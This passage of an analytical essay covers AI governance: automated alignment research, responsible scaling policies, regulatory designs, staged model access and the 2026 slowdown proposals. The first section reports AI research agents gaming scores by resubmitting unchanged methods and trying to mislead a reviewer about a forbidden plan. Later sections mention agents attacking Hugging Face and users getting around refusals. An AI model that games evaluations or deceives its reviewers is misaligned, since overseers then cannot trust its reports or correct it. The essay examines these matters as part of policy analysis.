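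The faults didn't disappear. In two runs on flattery, for instance, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, in 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours for one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. It does suggest that trying many ideas has become cheap, as an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers received $150.

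In a more realistic experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered the same ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix, so it is poor evidence about other faults.

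A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and some had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from this cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both carried out the research and checked it, so it may have overlooked the kinds of errors it tends to make.

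That possibility is more worrying in research without a clear test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident its next model was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

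Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability in some areas, because capability research gets feedback more easily. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Experiments take far longer for a fault that shows up only after an agent has worked for several days, and there is no test for a fault nobody has discovered. The researchers suggest building a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. This could shorten the time between an incident such as the one at Hugging Face and the first attempts to fix the problem.

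Whether AI speeds up learning as much as it speeds up capability depends on how much of the response lag is work that AI can do. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the lag must halve to keep society from falling further behind. If AI can do only a third of the work, the lag falls by at most a third, even if AI does its part instantly, and a third more doublings of capability will pass during each lag. If AI can do nine tenths of the work and does it ten times as fast, the lag falls by about four fifths, which is more than enough. The biology trial is probably closer to the first case, and searching records for stray agents is probably closer to the second.

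## Rules and institutions that can keep up

Finding a harm sooner shortens the response lag only if someone can act on the finding. One way to act is adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. An employer that teaches its staff to recognise phishing emails is adapting, whereas a developer that trains its model to refuse to write them is changing the capability.

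The researchers expect adaptation to matter more as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government can supervise a few large developers, but supervising every small company that can train a risky model would be impractical and, in their view, undesirable.

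### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. People identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, and then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The next round starts from whatever risk remains. The cycle resembles the learning loop, but it can begin with a forecast, before anyone is harmed.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Analysts first trace the path from the use of AI to its impact. The group uses a model to find and exploit a weakness, the grid goes offline, and people die because hospitals and water systems have no power. Evidence can come from tests of a model before release, data on how people use it, and reports of smaller attacks.

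In the second step, planners look for ways to block that path. They can make attacks harder or riskier (avoidance), for example through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. They can make attacks less likely to succeed (defence), perhaps by using AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They can also limit the damage from a successful attack (remedy) with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. In the third step, the grid operator and the government put the chosen measures in place and test them.

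The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose terrorists would attempt ten attacks a year, a fifth would succeed, and each success would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If avoidance reduces the attempts to eight, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $20 million. But if a better AI model then doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the loss rises to $80 million. Bernardi and colleagues therefore define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating the cycle, which is more demanding than having good defences at one moment.

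They intend their examples to help people think of possible measures and do not assess how well each would work. They also warn that knowledge alone may not lead to action, since society took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Organisations need money, skilled staff and the authority to act, and some measures need several countries to cooperate.

### Commitments made in advance

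In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Settling the response in advance can save time, because the developer should not have to start debating what to do when an evaluation finds that capability.

Anthropic published the first such policy for advanced AI, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that the commitments led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies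 within months of the first version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that 11 other companies had done so by early 2026.

If-then commitments have changed some companies' conduct, at a real cost. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its own framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs. OpenAI would probably not have spent that much on a framework that existed only for publicity, although the attack on Hugging Face gave it another strong reason to do so.

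A company can update its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic took 13 months to replace the first version of its policy, but it has since sped up. It issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and revised it four times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. The length of tasks that the best systems can complete doubles about every four months, so in principle the policy can easily keep pace with capability.

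The drawback is that the company bound by a rule also decides when to relax it. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic (2026) explains as a way to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company relaxed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient.

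### The pledge to pause

The hardest promise to keep is one that would stop a company's main business. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original version was more specific, saying the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

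Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped and others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

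Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether the "if" had been met. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

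The "then" part was also a problem. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined, expecting to specify them later, and it now doubted that one company could provide them. The research organisation RAND has judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a company commits to safeguards it can't provide, it has in effect committed to stop. As Williams and Freund point out, this gives the company an incentive not to admit that it has reached the threshold.

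Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals, grades its progress on them in public, and reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached one of these goals in October, almost three months early, with an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the outside participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. This is real progress, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

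Critics object first that Anthropic broke a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he argues that people had relied on the earlier commitments, and that abandoning them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Someone who took a job at Anthropic or opposed stricter laws because of the pledge can't go back and choose differently.

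Anthropic's defenders reply that the pledge was always conditional. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company could always revise the policy and had expressly reserved the right to drop key commitments if competitors made none. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed this exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, while the second allowed it whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments as promises to delay development "if needed", with no condition about competitors. So the exception was in the policy, but many people could reasonably have missed how much it weakened the promise.

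Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but later came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they would rather Anthropic admit that than make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic, which would have made it a credible warning to governments. A report in which the company calls the risk too high but defends the release would attract much less attention.

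They also identify a change that may matter more than the lost pledge. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. For its most demanding safeguards, it now starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If every company followed the old approach, all of them could stay at the strict level because none would have a reason to relax, but under the new one they could all stay at the lower level while each waits for the others. The new policy solves this collective action problem only if another company moves first or a government makes everyone move together.

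Clearer thresholds would be of limited help, because companies may not be able to tell whether they have crossed them. In version 3.4, one trigger for the strictest recommendations is AI capability improving at twice the rate expected without automated research, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, a range that falls on both sides of that threshold even if METR had measured exactly what the policy requires. Companies can commit to rules for handling such uncertainty, such as treating a threshold as crossed unless they can rule it out. Anthropic took this precautionary approach to biological risks, where the safeguards were affordable.

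Although Anthropic had dropped the pledge, on 30 November 2026 it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei wrote in the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So a company may pause without a rule that requires it, but a government or competitor can't plan around a decision that depends on what the company's leaders believe at the time. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

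### Codes, expiry dates, sandboxes and audits

A law can bind every company, but legislators are slow to change it. One solution is to put the general duty in the law and leave the technical detail to a standard or code. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can do so. The EU's AI Office can have the code revised without amending the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

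The effect of these laws on companies is easier to see in their documents than in how they build models. To comply with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another that it means. A kinder explanation is that the law defines catastrophic risk more precisely than the company's policy does. Leaving a law's details until later can also cause delays, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules.

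Numbers written into a law predictably go out of date. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing, a model as capable as those California's legislators had in mind will fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law requires a state agency to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

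Expiry dates force lawmakers or regulators to look at a rule again. One example followed the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated trading is thought to have played a part. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a trial of circuit breakers that was due to end in December. The circuit breakers paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also cites US stock markets as a case of regulation responding to automation.

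Regulators published their full explanation of the crash only on 30 September, 16 weeks after approving the remedy. They could act before they understood the crash because a pause in trading helps whatever the cause of the fall. They extended the trial several times, and in 2013 began replacing the circuit breakers with limits that block trades at prices too far from recent ones, partly because single mistaken trades had been setting off the pauses. But on one turbulent day in August 2015, the new system halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made some funds harder to price. Still, the exchanges stopped trading when the rule required it, so conduct changed within months, and regulators improved the rule as it was used. An expiry date would achieve much less if legislators renewed the rule each time without examining its results.

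In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a product under supervision, with some rules relaxed for a limited period. Utah set up an office for this in 2024. One of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers and risked breaking the law on unlicensed therapy. The agreement let the company correct violations before facing penalties, in return for safeguards and information. The office studied mental health chatbots more widely, and in 2025 the state passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health information.

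Utah went from opening the office to passing a law in about a year, a good result for a small programme, and the law binds companies that never entered the sandbox. Sandboxes suit products with one clear use, a willing company and harms that appear fairly soon. A trial with a few supervised users is unlikely to reveal a rare failure or the effects of talking to a chatbot for five years, and the companies that volunteer may be more careful than the rest. The economic case for limited trials is stronger than the evidence from sandboxes so far.

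Audit laws have the least encouraging record of these designs. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that employers use to choose among job applicants. If the software substantially replaces human judgement, the employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates, so if the software selects 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city can revise the method through its own rules, but the law does not require employers to do anything about a low ratio.

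In early 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports reported that they had searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 published audits. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some did not use such software and each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. That discretion is the law's main weakness, since an employer can avoid the audit by concluding that a person makes the final decision. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

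According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants third-party audits with the power to block unsafe systems, and a law against training or deploying more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. This would turn if-then commitments into legal duties and remove the disadvantage of acting alone. Mowshowitz supports the audits but asks who would decide whether a risk report is good enough, because he thinks an unwilling company could easily meet the requirement in form only. New York's experience suggests that his concern is justified. An audit law needs to define whom it covers, give an inspector the means to check, and state what happens after a bad result.

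### Adaptation outside regulation

Society can often adapt without a new law. Software companies can often write a repair, or patch, within days or weeks, but every owner of a vulnerable machine has to install it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious weakness in Windows in March 2017. When the WannaCry attack exploited that weakness 59 days later, it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, because many machines were still unpatched or were too old to receive the patch.

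AI could make such delays more dangerous. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. If attackers need two months to develop an attack, a quarter of the machines will still be exposed. If AI reduces that time to a week, about 85 per cent will be. AI can also help defenders, and Bernardi and colleagues cite a US government competition to develop such defences before the threat was widespread. At its final in August 2025, AI systems found 54 planted weaknesses and repaired 43. But quicker repairs won't help a hospital whose equipment can't run the new software, and replacing that equipment can take years.

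Schools can change a rule within months. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May. Neither decision required much evidence, and the hasty ban did little lasting damage because the schools reversed it quickly. Changing what schools teach takes far longer. England began a review of its national curriculum in July 2024, and the government plans for schools to start teaching the new version in September 2028. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double more than 12 times in between, so a curriculum that taught pupils how to check a claim would stay useful longer than one built around current AI products.

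Courts also deal quickly with small, clear problems. In March 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The judge fined them in June, and by then a judge in Texas had ordered lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-written text. Courts take years to decide who is liable for a new kind of harm, and a settlement can leave the question open. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, in October 2024 after her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court set a precedent. By then, the company had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s, which suggests that lawsuits and public pressure can change conduct before a verdict.

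Governments can pay people quickly if the necessary records and payment systems already exist. In March 2020, the UK government announced that it would cover most of the wages of workers sent home in the pandemic, and employers could claim the money a month later. The tax authority already held employers' payroll records. The rollout of Universal Credit, which merged six benefits into one, was much slower. It began in 2013, was originally due to be complete in 2017 and was still taking over older claims in 2025.

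Income support also suits slow harms because a government can help young people who can't find work without first deciding whether AI or remote work is responsible. It needs to know the cause only when it chooses a longer-term remedy, such as training or help changing occupations. Building a payment system that can expand in a crisis is a good example of resilience, because the system would be useful in many kinds of crisis and takes too long to build once one has begun.

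### Whether to act early

People who want to wait for better evidence before regulating AI have two good reasons. An early rule may target the wrong problem, and companies and officials then build their procedures around it. The rule may also prevent the use of AI that would have shown what the problem was. Narayanan and Kapoor call concerns about "runaway bureaucracy" credible for high-risk AI, but they also want regulators to act when new high-consequence uses appear.

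Waiting can also entrench mistakes, as Collingridge warned, and firms that have reorganised around a product have a reason to oppose rules against it. Bernardi and colleagues add that some harms become harder to deal with as they continue. Mass unemployment, for instance, might cause political unrest that leaves a government less able to help.

Whether to adopt a rule early depends partly on how long it would last if it proved to be a mistake. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rule is needed, in which case going without it would cause 20 units of harm. If it isn't needed, it causes one unit of harm for each year it remains in force. The expected benefit of acting early is 2 units, and the expected harm is 0.9 units a year. The rule is therefore worth adopting if the legislature can remove a mistaken version within about two years, but not if removal would take five. A two-year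 expiry date can make a rule worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be, provided the legislature renews it if it turns out to be needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid some of this dilemma by making resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Stronger cyber defences, backup systems and public institutions with enough expert staff would be useful either way. Similarly, the 2010 circuit breakers didn't require regulators to predict the next crash or agree on what had caused the last one. Unlike restrictions on a few developers, resilience still helps when dangerous models are cheap enough for anyone to train.

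This is a strong argument for starting on resilience now, especially as many of the measures take years, but a weaker one for relying on resilience alone. Bernardi and colleagues consider adaptation a complement to controls on AI capabilities and access. A backup generator limits the damage from a blackout, but no comparable remedy exists for a pandemic that has already spread worldwide or an AI system that people can no longer shut down. For harms like these, nearly all the protection has to come from avoidance and defence, and society needs both in place before the first serious case.

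## Gaining time through staged access or slower development

If defences have to be ready before the first serious case, society needs to build them faster or have more time to build them. Developers can provide more time through staged access or slower development. Staged access means giving a new system to only a few users at first, often defenders or testers. Slower development means building the system later. Staged access helps against misuse by outsiders, because most attackers have to wait, but it doesn't help with accidents inside the laboratory, because the model already exists there. Slower development can help in both cases, but it delays the benefits for everyone and loses much of its value if competitors carry on.

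### From GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI tried staged access in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and fake news. In February it published the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But in August two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 to train. Staged access therefore gained about six months before outsiders ended the delay.

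The blogger manton, in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), finds GPT-2 quaint in hindsight and therefore takes later warnings less seriously. Whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous, its staged release is a useful early measure of how long a developer can keep a capability to itself.

In 2026 the main reason developers held models back was the risk of hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, including large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and about 40 others that maintain important software. These organisations were to use it to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. One weakness Mythos found, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. In September the public still had no access to Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme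 caution’ with pace of AI*.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave ordinary users a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave a small group of testers the model's full cyber abilities. This protection depends on the refusals, and anyone who gets around them immediately has the restricted abilities. Keeping the whole model from the public avoids that problem, but then far fewer people can use it for harmless work.

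### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a general argument for using such delays. Like Bernardi and colleagues, she argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that falling costs will spread dangerous abilities unless governments impose increasingly intrusive controls. She would rather accept the spread and prepare in the time before it happens, which she calls an adaptation buffer.

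Open-weight models are a reasonable marker for the end of the buffer, because once developers publish the weights, nobody can withdraw them and users can strip out the safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that these models trail the best closed models by about four months overall. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks. With that lag, attackers could have obtained an open model comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

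These estimates compare models that outsiders can test. If a company used a capability privately for two months before anyone outside knew of it, the whole buffer is two months longer, but the public can't use those months to prepare unless the company tells them about the capability. Tests may also overstate how good an open model is if its developer trained it with the tests in mind. Attackers would then have to wait longer than the estimates suggest for an open model that is equally good in practice.

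Four to seven months is short compared with the time organisations take to repair their software. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined critical weaknesses that a US government list identified as already being exploited by attackers. After patches became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these weaknesses, and about 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year. If the number of unfixed weaknesses halved every 55 days, a fifth would remain after four months and about 7 per cent after seven.

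But defenders must find a weakness and write a patch before owners can install one. If that takes two months, 46 per cent of the weaknesses will still be open at the end of a four-month buffer and 15 per cent at the end of a seven-month one. The true figures may be higher, because halving at a steady rate would leave only 1 per cent open after a year, and Verizon found 8 per cent. Each patch also shows attackers where the weakness was, so they can exploit it against owners who haven't yet updated.

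AI may be adding to the queue of security issues that need fixing. By late November 2026, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 in its own systems. Parekh, in *AI* (2026), reports that the company's own models found many of them. Amodei considered the number representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The total doesn't show how serious the issues were, and some may have been trivial. Still, if each took an hour to check and repair, 18,000 would keep 100 people busy for four and a half weeks. Most hospitals and town councils can't spare that many people, as Anthropic can.

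Early access tends to go to organisations that were already better protected. This is less unfair when the organisation maintains software that others use, since one repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. Early access is harder to defend when it gives, say, a bank an advantage over smaller banks. The developer also decides who counts as a defender, which is a lot of power for a private company. Governments could reduce these problems by choosing some early users and paying for repairs at organisations that lack staff.

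A developer can also lengthen the buffer. Rivals can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, so restricting access limits what they can copy. Theft could end the buffer immediately, because someone who steals the weights doesn't have to reproduce the research. This is one reason Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on separate, highly restricted computers.

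Even a well-protected seven-month buffer helps only with defences that people can build in that time. People can repair a web browser within seven months, but replacing hospital equipment that can't run new software takes much longer. For slower defences, the capability itself would have to arrive later.

### Calls to slow down

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety protocols, and governments would impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

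By 2026 some AI companies were asking for the means to slow down. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued for a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Their essay, *When AI builds itself*, is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. They wanted a global mechanism for slowing down, loosely modelled on agreements to limit nuclear missiles. Scientific American reports that Anthropic gave few specifics. It quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, really wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

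The next month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier (about 1,337, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter). The signatories wanted the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control how fast advanced AI develops, but they did not ask for an immediate pause. Sam Altman, whose company's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, said AI development might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", NDTV reports. In its reply to the statement, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

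In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted evaluators embedded in companies, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

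Agreeing to slow down committed the chief executives to little at that stage, because nobody had said how much to slow down or for how long. It was still a large change from 2023, when most of the people asking for a pause did not run the leading laboratories.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies stopped some of their work in 2026, partly because of the incidents that summer. Some of these decisions delayed the development of a capability, while others only delayed people's access to one.

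| Company and date | What stopped | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Capability | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Capability | No end date announced |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Capability | At least six weeks, until January |
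| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Access | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to develop stronger ones | Capability | 14 days after training |

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Amodei ruled out a security incident as the reason for Anthropic's delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers.

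OpenAI announced less about its second pause. At the end of November, it cited the pause as a costly choice made without knowing whether competitors applied similar standards. InfoCom reports that TechCrunch had asked whether the pause was still in force, but outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's statement.

The time horizon of the best systems doubles every four months, so six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Six weeks is long enough for some stages of the learning loop. METR and Redwood, for example, corrected the first explanation of the Hugging Face attack in 36 days. But it makes almost no difference to a law that takes three years. For capability to double no more than twice in three years, the industry would have to move at less than a quarter of its recent pace throughout.

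The evidence that the pauses made anyone safer is still thin. Most of it is the companies' own statements about what they did, such as moving staff or fixing security issues. Those are real steps, but a company could have taken many of them without pausing. The September breakout at OpenAI also came soon after its first pause. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January, but it hasn't published a test that others could use to judge whether it should be.

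Some critics doubt that the companies are giving up much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic kept releasing new models in the months before its announcement. manton adds that a pause suits a company that already earns billions of dollars from existing products. But Anthropic put over 100 valuable researchers on other work and delayed its own product while competitors continued. Its share price rose about 8 per cent on the day, so investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company. That reaction may make the next delay a little easier.

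### The November proposals

Within nine days in November, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic made three proposals for slowing AI development under common rules. In the first, published on 22 November, Pachocki called on developers to agree on measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to A News. Because the proposal relies on agreement, it would not bind a developer that refused.

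On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Society could change these limits as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They also proposed that a developer prove it has adequate safeguards before crossing a set capability threshold. At the first threshold, the developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor what its model does. OpenAI chose monitoring because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

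To define the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text as a series of *N* short pieces, called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to the token that actually follows. If that probability is *p*ᵢ for token *i*, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so a developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a perplexity threshold, whereas it can test for hacking ability only once the model exists.

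Comparing companies' models by perplexity is difficult, as Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity depends on the text and on how the model divides it. A model that reads four characters at a time with a perplexity of 16 predicts text exactly as well as one that reads two at a time with a perplexity of 4. Analysts can correct for that by calculating the score per character, but perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Two models can predict text equally well even if one is far more capable because it has learned to reason step by step or use a computer. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

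Perplexity is especially unsuitable for OpenAI's other aim, limiting how far AI surpasses people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of that time beat people at predicting the next token. By that measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it could do few human jobs. OpenAI would need other tests to define the limit, and it has not yet proposed a number. It also left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

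Amodei's proposal, published the same day, would put the rules into law for companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as sales. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. A company that followed all the rules would still be liable for harm under existing law.

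Amodei proposes a law to slow recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. He compares this to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running out of control. Anthropic's voluntary version sets a 14-day wait and exempts safety and security work.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much AI speeds up research. During the wait, researchers can keep using the old model. If the new model would make their work *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays its successor by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, provided that developing the successor takes longer than the wait. With *s* at 1.3, a 90-day wait delays the successor by about 21 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by about three. With *s* at 10, the 90-day wait delays it by 81 days. The rule therefore slows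 a company only slightly while AI helps modestly with research, and slows it most in the case that Amodei fears, where each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

The wait also gives people time to study the new model before it influences its successors. Fourteen days may be too few, since OpenAI took 12 days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and Anthropic missed a break-in for at least 12 weeks. A company will learn little from the wait unless someone uses it to search the model's records and test its behaviour.

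Amodei's fifth rule would make further training and deployment depend on matching safety standards. He calls the plan an early outline, and the most important details are missing. The law would have to specify where the thresholds are, which agency sets them and how much better a model must be before the waiting period applies. The last detail matters because a company could avoid a rule that applies only to large improvements by releasing a series of small ones, each just below the limit.

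### Rivals who do not slow down

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause mainly because competitors would carry on. A law binding every US company would solve that problem within the country.

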